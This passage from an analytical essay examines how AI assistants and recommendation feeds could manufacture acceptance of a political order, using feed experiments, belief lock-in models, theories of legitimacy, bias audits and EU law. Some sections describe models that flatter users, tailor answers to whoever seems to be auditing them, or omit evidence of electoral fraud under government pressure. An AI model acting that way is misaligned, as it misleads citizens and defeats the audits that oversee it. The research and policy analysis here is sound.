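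This matters for how long a political order lasts because the effects of controlling a feed could outlast the control itself. In the hypothetical country, the platform could promote the governing party's supporters for a few months and then return to neutral ranking. Auditors who then examined the algorithm would find nothing wrong, but many people's feeds would still contain more of the party's supporters than before. If a new government required chronological feeds, that would not remove the extra supporters either. The effect might still fade as people unfollowed accounts or lost interest in them, but seven weeks is too short to tell how fast.

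### Moving hostile posts up and down

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested one kind of content by running the researchers' own ranking system on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model looked for political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved these posts far down for some people and added more of them for others.

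A 2024 draft of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The draft equates each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be close to zero. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were reading, but not in the survey the day after the experiment ended. Because that survey came so soon, nobody knows how long the warmer or colder feelings towards the opposing party lasted.

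Nearly three-quarters of the participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything". The extension also did not measurably change how often people used X or how often they liked or reposted what they saw. A platform's owner could therefore make a similar change without driving users away, and probably without most of them noticing. In Kyriazis and Lou's model, manipulation always saves some regimes when a regime gives up almost nothing by manipulating a little. This experiment suggests that reordering a feed can meet that condition, at least until someone outside the company records what people see.

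### Elections, prosecutors and the political system

Most of these studies measured attitudes to parties, candidates and policies, but some of the 2020 experiments asked about legitimacy directly. Iyer reports that removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on people's confidence in political institutions or their belief that the election was legitimate, and leaving Facebook or Instagram did not affect their belief in the election's legitimacy either. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* quotes a *Science* news report that gives the same result for people whose feeds the researchers had changed. But all these experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. If feeds affect belief in legitimacy mainly through the accounts people come to follow, experiments that leave those accounts in place will tend to miss the effect.

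Only one outcome in the X study relates closely to legitimacy. People who objected to the investigations into Trump described them as contrary to the rule of law and harmful to democracy, which is a judgement that prosecutors were not using their power rightfully. Switching on the algorithm made that judgement more common. However, these people were accusing prosecutors of breaking the rules of American democracy, not rejecting the rules themselves. Someone who believes an election was stolen may still firmly believe that elections should decide who governs.

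## Could influence over AI systems make acceptance of an order reinforce itself?

An AI system that changes what people believe may later be trained on what those people write. In the hypothetical country, citizens who accept the party's story about world prices keep the party in office and repeat the story in text used to train the next assistant. An AI system could therefore add to Mahoney's legitimation cycle, because people's past judgements would shape the answers they read next.

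Researchers have evidence for the separate steps. Conversations with assistants change opinions, people who write with a slanted assistant produce slanted posts, and Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by training it on scripted news. But nobody has followed a belief through all of these steps. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which using AI makes people write more alike, and AI then trains on what they wrote. It notes that the full loop remains unstudied. Most of what we know about it comes from mathematical models.

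### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a loop would trap a population in a false belief. In its model, one assistant and a group of users try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how far wages at home lag behind those abroad. Each user keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors, and combines them with the assistant's report. That report combines all the users' beliefs.

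The trust matrix is a grid of numbers showing how much weight each participant gives to every other participant's stated belief. A weight of 1 means taking the belief as seriously as its holder does, 0.1 means treating it as ten times less precise, and 0 means ignoring it. The assistant gives each user a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant a weight of λ₂. All other entries are zero because the users never talk to each other.

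The users' one mistake is to treat the assistant as an independent source. Suppose a user believes that the wage gap is 10% and the assistant learns this. Its next report shifts slightly towards 10%. The user takes the report as confirmation, becomes more confident, and passes the extra confidence back to the assistant. In this way, every user counts the same evidence twice.

With N participants, each trip from the assistant to the users and back multiplies the assistant's earlier confidence by

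(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs reach the truth if and only if this number is at most 1.

With 100 users and one assistant, N is 101. If trust is 0.08 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64. An old belief comes back at 64% of its original strength after one round, 41% after two and 26% after three, while new measurements keep arriving, so the errors average out. If trust is 0.12 in each direction, the product is 1.44, and an old belief comes back at 144% of its original strength, then 207%, then 299%. People's initial errors soon outweigh everything they measure later, and people become increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

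This threshold may be harder to cross in practice than in the model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the assistant divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the threshold would be λ₂ = 1 regardless of the number of users, so users would have to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves to cross it.

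The proof also doesn't establish how wrong people will be. In this model their errors are random, and the errors of a hundred people partly cancel out, so the group might settle quite close to the truth. The errors also don't favour anyone, and the model includes no defender of the order who wants people to believe something in particular.

### Simulated users and real ones

To see how the loop might affect opinions, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play the users and another copy play an expert authority. They argued over four claims from a Reddit forum, such as that a falling population is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised the agents' beliefs, and the agents read the summary and revised their views. Opinion ended near one extreme on all four topics, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, including one topic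 where the agents had started in two opposing camps.

These simulations are weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have changed their minds. Language models also resemble each other more than people do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of models begin a discussion with about a third of the diversity of human groups.

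Experiments that include people have had mixed results, according to a short review in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). In one, interaction between people and AI amplified small biases. In another, stories revised by all-AI groups lost variety, while groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. A third found preliminary signs that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

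Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a website other than OpenAI's. They extracted the subjects users raised and measured their diversity by how closely related they were, concentrating on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. If new versions learn from users and then narrow what users think about, diversity should start falling faster whenever the site switches to a newer version. They found this change at all three switches they could examine. Among the heaviest 1% of users, six analyses all pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

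Diversity also rose in some cases. Over the year, the range of moral, political and religious subjects narrowed among people talking to GPT-4 but widened among those talking to GPT-3.5. Light users brought up more varied subjects the more they used the models. They may have been discovering new uses, or those who found the answers too uniform may have stopped using the models.

Even the declines are hard to interpret. The data record what people asked about, and people can discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing about them more. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped when the versions changed.

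### Adding conversation and a defender

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds conversation between people to a similar model. Everyone starts with one piece of evidence, and the best possible estimate is the simple average of all the pieces. People belong to either a larger or a smaller group and listen mostly to their own group, but also to an AI system that trains on everyone's beliefs.

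In such a divided society, the larger group already has too much influence. An AI system that retrains quickly copies this distortion and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain retraining speed, almost no way of weighting the training data improves on having no AI in every case they consider. The cases cover a given range of segregation and any amount of use by each group. With slower retraining, some weightings do help.

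A defender of the order could intervene by changing the weighting. If the larger group is twice the size of the smaller, it makes up 67% of the population. When it supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the system always leaves people further from the truth than they would have been without it. The group could reach that share because it writes more or because a platform favours its posts. A government that fills the web with its own text, as Waight and colleagues describe, would have a comparable effect.

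Acemoglu and colleagues don't model anyone who wants a particular belief to prevail. The equation below adds such an actor, the defender, to a very simple feedback loop. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it.

Support next period = (1 − m)e + m[(1 − k)s + k]

Here s is the share of people who support the order now, and e is the share who would support it if they judged by experience alone. Reliance on AI, m, runs from 0 to 1. The defenders' weight, k, is the part of the AI system's answers that always favours the order, while the rest reflects current opinion.

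Support starts at 0.7. Then wages fall, and e drops to 0.3.

| Reliance on AI (m) | Defenders' weight (k) | Periods until support is below half | Where support settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Never | 0.65 |

Heavy reliance on AI delays the fall in support even when the defenders have no influence, because the system keeps repeating what people thought before wages fell. The defenders' influence determines the level at which support settles. A defenders' weight above 0.1 keeps support above half permanently when m is 0.8, but the weight has to exceed 0.6 when m is 0.4.

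The delay can also hurt those in power. If a government improved its record after years of failure, an AI system that repeated the public's old disapproval would slow the government's recovery of public approval.

A reliance of 0.8 is far above anything in the surveys, in which only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. The equation also assumes that AI systems learn of changes in opinion immediately, that everyone relies on them equally, and that this reliance never changes. It describes support, which is only one of the things that keep a regime in place.

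### What a defender would want people to think

The defenders in this illustration want everyone to agree with them, but *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) argues that a ruling elite may prefer a divided public. In the paper's model, the elite needs majority support for each policy and can pay to shift opinion, though each additional point costs more than the last. As circumstances change, the elite may want one policy this year and its opposite the next.

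A single elite then does best either to leave opinion alone or to move it towards an even split, because it may later want to reverse a policy, and that costs less when the public is divided. If 80% of people support the policy, the elite would have to move opinion by 30 points to bring support down to 50%. If 55% support it, the elite would have to move opinion by only five points, which would cost one thirty-sixth as much if costs rise with the square of the distance. As AI lowers the cost of persuasion, the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster and from more starting points.

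When two opposed elites take turns in power, however, a divided public is also easy for the rival to win over. The elite in power may therefore push opinion just far enough that its rival would not find it worthwhile to win back a majority, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". For example, if the rival would be willing to shift opinion by at most 15 points, a policy with 65% support is safe.

Cheaper persuasion makes such positions harder to hold. Suppose the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the distance opinion is moved. If that cost falls to a quarter of its former level, the rival can afford to move opinion by 30 points, and a position is safe only with 80% support. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, once persuasion is cheap enough, neither side can secure its position, and both move the public back towards an even split.

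Kunievsky's model is about opinions on policies. Its single elite stays in power whatever the public thinks, so the model can't show whether the elite would also want people divided over its right to rule. A real ruling party probably wouldn't want that. The party in the hypothetical country might use the assistant to keep citizens evenly split on tariffs, so that the party could adopt either policy, while also using it to tell all of them that only an experienced government can manage trade. An auditor who tested the assistant only for balance on tariffs would miss the slant that matters most for the party's legitimacy.

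### Entrenchment or correction

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to gradually weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, which they call gradual disempowerment. Today all three serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces people's labour and judgement, that dependence shrinks, and voting and consumer choice may lose influence. Culture also has a feedback loop, because AI systems learn from what earlier systems wrote. One of their examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose conversations people shared widely online, where later models could learn from them.

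In this account, an order could last longer because public acceptance had stopped mattering. The secure rulers Weber described could ignore their subjects but still needed guards and officials to accept them. A ruler who used AI systems for those jobs might not need even their acceptance. This would be an example of Mahoney's power explanation, and evidence about persuasion has little bearing on it.

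Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, gives beliefs a larger role. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where parties choose candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Voters live on state payments and vote for whoever offers the most, while the same companies shape what people think is good. Hadshar is particularly worried about how journalists and judges will get their information, because they can check the powerful more directly than most voters.

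Hadshar would not expect such extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at the level it had reached in December 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, likewise points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Other writers think assistants will make it harder for those in power to mislead people. Hvylya reports that the philosopher Dan Williams describes language models as "a kind of anti-social media" that moves the public away from populist narratives and towards expert opinion. Matthews gives an example in *Pro-social media*. After an American immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives who had come to the discussion through Elon Musk, Grok's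 owner. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, which Matthews attributes to their very similar training data.

Two studies give this view some support. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly leaned the same way as the economists' consensus, but did worse where the economists disagreed. According to an extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch reported in the Financial Times that Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, and that all four moved people away from extreme positions.

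UnHerd (2026) objected that Burn-Murdoch had used simulated users, an unproven method, and had ignored models' tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them. According to the extract, the result held after accounting for this tendency, which partly answers the second objection, but the objection to simulated users still stands.

DeepSeek behaved much like its American competitors on ordinary questions of policy and society, but Waight and colleagues found it the most favourable to China of the models they compared. So an assistant's answers can match expert opinion on most subjects and still protect a government on the few that matter to that government. The assistant's accuracy elsewhere may make people more willing to believe it on those subjects.

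Expert agreement can also help keep an order in place. Matthews compares assistants to American television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. The networks relied heavily on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for supporting the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble because the national mood had changed. The networks followed that change instead of leading it, and a system that learns from existing opinion would tend to do the same. According to Hvylya, Williams also acknowledges that experts are "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of views.

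### What could weaken the loop

Competition should discourage companies from slanting their AI systems. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's argument that companies hoping to profit from selling expert-level intelligence have little reason to build partisan or misleading systems, and would face legal and reputational risks if they did. This argument is strongest where customers can leave and courts are independent. A company that needs a government's licence risks more by offending the government than by slanting its system.

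How much a rival assistant helps depends on what it learns from. In the illustration, support never falls below half when m is 0.8 and k is 0.25. Suppose half of people's reliance moves to a second assistant that the defenders can't influence. If this assistant reflects current opinion, support still settles at 0.53, because much of that opinion came from the slanted assistant. If it instead reports what experience suggests, support drops below half after one period and settles at 0.40.

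Many real rivals may resemble the assistant that repeats current opinion, because developers train on much of the same text. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that mixing models from different families raised a group's diversity score from about 6.5 to about 9.5. Human groups score roughly three times as high as the groups without this mix. Acemoglu and colleagues find that having several specialised systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of a subject, is always better than having none. They also find that replacing these systems with one general system makes people's beliefs about at least one subject less accurate.

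Foreign assistants learn partly from people outside the defenders' reach, which gives a government a reason to block them. Open models can also slow the loop, because a downloaded model's weights stay fixed and don't absorb later changes in public opinion. But the model keeps whatever slant it already had, and to answer questions about recent events it has to search the web, where the defenders may have published a great deal.

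Personalised assistants would not all draw people towards the same view. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who wrote with a model that learned from them. A measure of the variety in their language ended at about 0.06 when the model adapted only to the group, and at about 0.17 when it adapted only to each author. This result concerns language rather than belief, but a personalised assistant might similarly leave a government's critics critical and keep its supporters loyal for longer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which people rely more on an assistant because it fits their existing preferences, and the assistant then holds them to those preferences.

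Developers can also train models on things they can check without asking anyone's opinion. Qiu and colleagues list this and people's own fact-checking as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are. But nobody can check this way whether a government deserves to rule. Claims about wages can be checked, but in many countries the government publishes the figures.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, show how much could depend on checking. Errors in their model pass between people and AI systems, and AI systems retrain on the result. Before any filtering by regulators, their equations imply that errors die out if

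(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

where δ is the share of error that people remove by checking or forgetting, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and α is how much errors grow or shrink as people pass them on. If people get half their information from AI and errors grow by 20% in retelling, removing 5% gives 1.05, and errors keep growing. Removing 20% gives 0.88, and they fade. These errors are accidental. A defender would go on adding new ones.

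Direct experience is the limit on this reinforcement that defenders control least. An assistant can persuade workers whose pay fell that world prices were the cause, but it can't persuade them that their pay rose. Experience can also change how much people trust the assistant, which the illustration holds fixed. With the defenders' weight at 0.25, support settles at 0.65 as long as reliance stays at 0.8. If enough people conclude that the assistant is covering for the government, and reliance drops to 0.6, support falls to 0.49. Hadshar makes the related point that people might stop using egregiously bad AI systems, so the more worrying systems are those good enough that people keep using them.

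## How can manufactured acceptance be told from informed consent, and what limits control?

An AI assistant can keep support for a government high by telling people the truth about it. In the least corrupt countries that Guriev and colleagues studied, approval of the government rose as mobile internet spread. An assistant that accurately described a well-run election could have the same effect. So if people accept a political order for longer where they rely on AI systems, that alone does not show that anyone has manipulated them. Weber's concept of legitimacy does not distinguish manufactured acceptance from informed consent, because it counts every belief that an order is right, however people came to hold it. Separating the two requires a partly normative standard for judging how people formed their beliefs.

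### Acceptance that power has produced

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a state which claims authority over people, instead of merely overpowering them, owes each of them a justification. Under what he called the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of that justification does not count if the power being justified produced it. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2021), Aytac gives the example of a state that indoctrinates its citizens through its own media. The justification is then circular, since citizens consider their rulers reliable only because the rulers taught them to.

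The political theorist Steven Lukes explains why a lack of complaints is poor evidence of consent. His *Power*, first published in 1974, compares three views of how power works. On the simplest view, the powerful win open disputes, as when a governing party outvotes the opposition. Critics pointed out that the powerful also keep grievances off the agenda, for instance by denying a protest movement a hearing. Lukes added a third view, in which the powerful shape what people want and notice, so that no grievance forms. People then accept their place because they think it natural or can imagine no alternative. Lukes argues that anyone who treats the absence of grievances as proof of genuine consensus has ruled out manipulated consensus by definition.

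To show that power has manufactured people's acceptance, a researcher has to say what they would want without it. Lukes calls this their real interests and insists that evidence can support or refute claims about them. This is the most disputed part of the theory because researchers may mistake their own preferences for other people's interests.

Williams's principle has a similar difficulty, as he acknowledged, because it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief. All political convictions have causes. Most people in democracies first heard that elections are fair from a state-paid teacher. If any state influence disqualified a belief, nobody's acceptance of any political order would count. Williams thought we can recognise that history shaped our convictions without giving them up.

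Aytac draws a narrower test from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. If people discover that they accept a claim only because of someone's power, they have no reason to go on accepting it. The test is whether they can independently check what the powerful told them. For example, someone who learned about elections at school can later watch votes being counted or read about elections elsewhere.

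### Two assistants and one election

Suppose the governing party in the hypothetical country wins the next election. A law requires the AI assistant to explain how officials count the votes, and its explanation is correct. Every party may send observers, and each polling station posts its totals publicly. Trust in the result rises. The government's power helped to cause that trust, but people who found out about the law would still have good reasons to trust the result, because they could ask an opposition observer or add up the totals themselves.

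Suppose instead that the developer, afraid of losing its licence, makes the assistant leave out credible evidence that officials altered the totals in several districts. Every sentence in its answers may still be true, but people's trust now depends partly on the omission, and those who discovered it would lose a reason they thought they had for that trust. Williams wrote that liberals protect free speech in the first instance so that citizens can know whether the state is meeting the demand for justification, and the missing evidence would help them judge this.

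The word "sole" makes the test too lenient for the second case. A voter who watched an honest count at one polling station has an independent reason to trust the result, even if the assistant hid fraud elsewhere. A more useful question is how much trust would remain if people learned what had shaped the answers. Researchers could measure this by telling users of both assistants about the government's role, showing them anything the assistant had left out, and asking again whether they trusted the result. News of interference may reduce trust by itself, so the difference between the two groups matters more than the fall in either one.

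Leaving something out is not always manipulation, because a good assistant also leaves out invented claims of fraud. Somebody has to judge which evidence is credible, and courts that answer to the governing party can't do that. The test therefore works only where the defenders don't control every source of evidence.

Aytac objects that Williams's principle also condemns too much. Some people identify with a government, and therefore accept it, because it is harsh towards a group they dislike. The government's use of power has produced their acceptance without coercing them, and Aytac regards this as a bias in their thinking, not as domination. The case is similar when an assistant flatters a government's supporters only because it was trained on user ratings that favoured agreement. The principle may also cover too little, since it was meant for states. A company that defends its own control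 over AI can shape what users believe about that control without being able to coerce them.

### Audits that change one thing

An audit can show whether an assistant applies different standards to different governments, though not whether anyone's consent is informed. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models descriptions of international conflicts in which only the names of the countries change. It compares the paired answers on framing, arguments, moral reasoning, how serious the act sounds, and who is held responsible. Fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts serve as controls. Every model tested gave uneven answers to legally identical cases.

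Such a result shows unequal treatment but not its cause. The training text may simply contain more criticism of one country than of another.

A further problem with audits that change only the language, like those of Waight and colleagues, is that a score may change because the translated question means something slightly different rather than because the model takes a different position. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a standard political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, and warns against treating language as a neutral channel.

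Swiss referendums provide a more concrete test, since voters answered the same questions in several languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 voted almost identically in four languages, while Mistral and Llama models often changed their votes depending on the language. The differences between the models' German and French answers did not clearly track the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. In this case, local opinion does not seem to explain why a model's answers depend on the language.

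Grok and Mistral voted No about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which suggests a tendency to reject change rather than an ideology. A left–right score could make such a model look moderate, but if this tendency extended to questions about how a country should be governed, the model would favour whatever political order already existed.

Audit results also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) repeated three common questionnaires on six leading models, and all six leaned left. The researchers then changed only the identity of the person asking. They argue that audit scores partly reflect how a model adjusts its answers to suit the kind of person who seems to be auditing it. An assistant could therefore pass an audit and still treat ordinary citizens differently.

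### Whom an assistant answers

In September 2026 Timoneda proposed that auditors stop looking for an assistant's single political position and study its "speech regime" instead. A speech regime is the policy that determines whether an assistant answers a political question, which position it takes and what else it conveys, given the topic and what it knows about the user. Timoneda distinguishes five types:

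| Type | Whom it gives a position | Does the position depend on the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes | GPT on abortion |
| Fixed position | Most users | No | GPT and Claude on climate change |
| Abstainer | Few or none | No | Gemma on abortion |
| Selective abstainer | Some kinds of user more than others | Sometimes | Claude on abortion |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes | Grok and DeepSeek on abortion |

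An average score can hide differences in how assistants respond to users. An assistant that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that agrees with everyone could all score 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemma, an open model from Google, declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers about abortion. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. All six systems readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that they hold back on politics because of policy rather than inability.

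Refusals can also depend on language. Timoneda cites a 2025 study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19% of those asked in English.

Comparing versions of the same assistant can show when its behaviour changed. When Grok stopped agreeing with liberals about abortion, its average position moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, counting refusals as 5. The older version, Grok 3, is no longer available to test, so Timoneda could compare the two only by using saved conversations. Auditors who want to detect political interference need to start archiving answers before they suspect any. Archives can help them date a change, but not identify who wanted it. A change limited to answers about one government, soon after it threatened the developer, would be stronger evidence of pressure than a general shift.

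### Whether people mean what they say

Audits examine only the assistant's answers. Researchers can test whether those answers change beliefs outside an experiment by interviewing the same people repeatedly while a company launches its assistant in one place after another. Suppose trust in the courts rises from 60% to 62% where an assistant is already available, and falls from 58% to 57% where it is not. The estimated effect is 2 − (−1) = 3 percentage points. Cantoni and colleagues used the same logic to study textbook changes that Chinese provinces made in different years.

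The estimate is sound only if trust would have changed in parallel in both places without the assistant. But companies don't choose launch dates at random. They may start with rich countries, common languages or friendly regulators, and people elsewhere can often get access before the official launch. This design also measures the effect of having the assistant at all. Isolating the effect of a slant would require comparing two otherwise similar assistants, or studying one whose slant changed at different times in different places.

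In an autocracy, people may also lie to the interviewer. A list experiment gives them some protection. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups, show one group a list of three political figures, and ask how many of them each person supports, but not which ones. The other group sees the same list with the country's ruler added. If the first group supports 1.6 figures on average and the second supports 2.3, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% of people support the ruler. If 90% say they support the ruler when asked directly, preference falsification may account for the 20-point gap.

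In Russia, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in early 2015 and estimated that about 80% of people supported Putin, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. They concluded that his popularity was largely real. When they repeated the exercise several years later, the gap between the two figures was larger, but they warned that the method may have lowered the estimates, because people sometimes undercount when a list gets longer, whatever the extra item is.

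The gap in China appears to be wider. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 points. In a 2024 article, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Most people in both countries still appeared to support those in power, so neither set of results suggests that fear alone produces public approval. The results also don't show whether the support was well informed.

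List experiments could show whether official teaching changes beliefs or only teaches people what to say, a question Cantoni and colleagues had to leave open. If a slanted assistant raised support in direct answers but not in list experiments, it would have taught people the acceptable answer without persuading them.

The drawback is imprecision. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the 70% estimate above would have a margin of error of about eight points, compared with about one point for a direct question to all 2,000.

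### A study of the whole chain

A year-long trial of a slanted and an unslanted assistant would test only the effect on beliefs. To test whether the slant also helps a political order last, researchers would randomly assign the two assistants to whole towns, because neighbours talk to each other. They would save the assistants' answers, add list experiments to the direct survey questions, and record behaviour as well as beliefs. They would then train the next version of each assistant on text from its own towns and repeat the trial. Finally, they would check whether the political order lasted longer where the slanted assistant was in use.

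The first obstacle is that small effects require very large samples to detect. If the slant changed hidden support by three percentage points, researchers using list experiments would need about 113,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more after accounting for similarities among people in the same town.

The survival of regimes is even harder to study, because all the towns in a country have the same government. Researchers would have to compare countries, and regimes seldom fall. Suppose that 3% of autocracies without controlled assistants fall each year, that controlled assistants halve this rate, and that there are 30 countries of each kind. Researchers would need about 50 years of data to have the same chance of detecting the difference. By then, AI systems would be very different from those at the start. Countries with controlled assistants would also differ from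 the others in many other ways, including how their governments treat opponents.

The study would also deliberately mislead people about their own government, possibly before an election. An independent ethics board would probably refuse it, and a government that agreed to it might well want to learn how to mislead people more effectively. Researchers will therefore probably keep testing the links separately and studying the effects of changes that companies and governments make for their own reasons. This makes outside access to the systems especially important.

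### Rules and disclosure at AI companies

Several safeguards can limit how people in power influence what AI systems say. One is publishing system prompts. Anthropic began doing this for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI did the same for Grok in 2025 after the assistant promoted claims about white genocide. Outsiders can spot a crude political instruction in a published prompt, but they can't see the effects of post-training or filters there. They also have to trust that the company uses the prompt it publishes.

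Disclosure of government pressure is less developed. Google reports how often governments ask it to remove content, and OpenAI reports government requests for user data. Neither report would necessarily include an official's private suggestion that a model describe the economy differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules on political even-handedness. OpenAI's published rules for its models include the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". According to Timoneda, OpenAI tests for bias with about 500 prompts, which include versions of its questions written with five different political slants. Anthropic asks its models to argue for opposing positions, compares the answers, and publishes scores for its own models and some competitors'.

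These tests make a promise of neutrality measurable, but both use single questions. Neither company's document specifies how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. On a scale where 10 means abortion should always be legal, GPT's average answer in Timoneda's longer conversations ranged from 4.82 to 8.40, depending on the user's politics. Timoneda suggests that developers publish, with each new version, how many users get an answer, how much that number and the answers depend on users' politics, and what refusals convey.

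Even-handedness is also the wrong standard for some questions about legitimacy. An assistant would mislead voters if it gave an unsupported official denial the same weight as credible evidence of electoral fraud.

### European law

The European Union can require disclosure that companies don't offer voluntarily. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is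 therefore no evidence of how these duties affect ChatGPT.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism, which could include how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study those risks. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers without that approval may collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface, but most conversations are private.

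The law has gaps. The classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the duties extend to answers the model gives without searching. Companies must undergo an independent audit every year, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that they choose their own auditors.

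Very large services must also offer users at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling them. This duty targets the link between what systems show and what people believe. Its effect may be small for existing users, since Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the political changes associated with switching it on. The plainer warnings that Epstein and colleagues placed on biased search results had a measurable effect, but such warnings are possible only after someone has detected the bias.

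### More than one provider

Competition between assistants could limit the effect of a slant on beliefs and weaken the feedback from those beliefs into later models. Ball and Hackemann recommend it, along with better auditing and public education. But competition works only if the assistants differ. Amayuelas and colleagues studied 11 models from five countries and found that each model's pattern of positions across languages and topics correlated fairly well with the average of the other ten (0.61). They also compared passages arguing for and against the same proposals and judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. These mostly concerned gender, immigration and climate change, and all the models leaned in the same direction.

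Breaking up control of the technology may not be enough either. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) argue that decentralised platforms tend to reproduce existing power structures. They want marginalised communities to be able to redesign and govern the platforms themselves instead of relying on well-meaning engineers. The paper proposes a way to design such platforms but does not test whether they would resist a government.

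### The same tools in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann object that the methods developers use to make AI systems safe will serve any purpose. A technique that makes a model follow written principles more reliably will do so even when a censor writes them, and rewriting the principles takes less work than collecting thousands of new human ratings. They don't want developers to stop this research, because it prevents serious harm. They propose counting control of a model as misuse when it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it.

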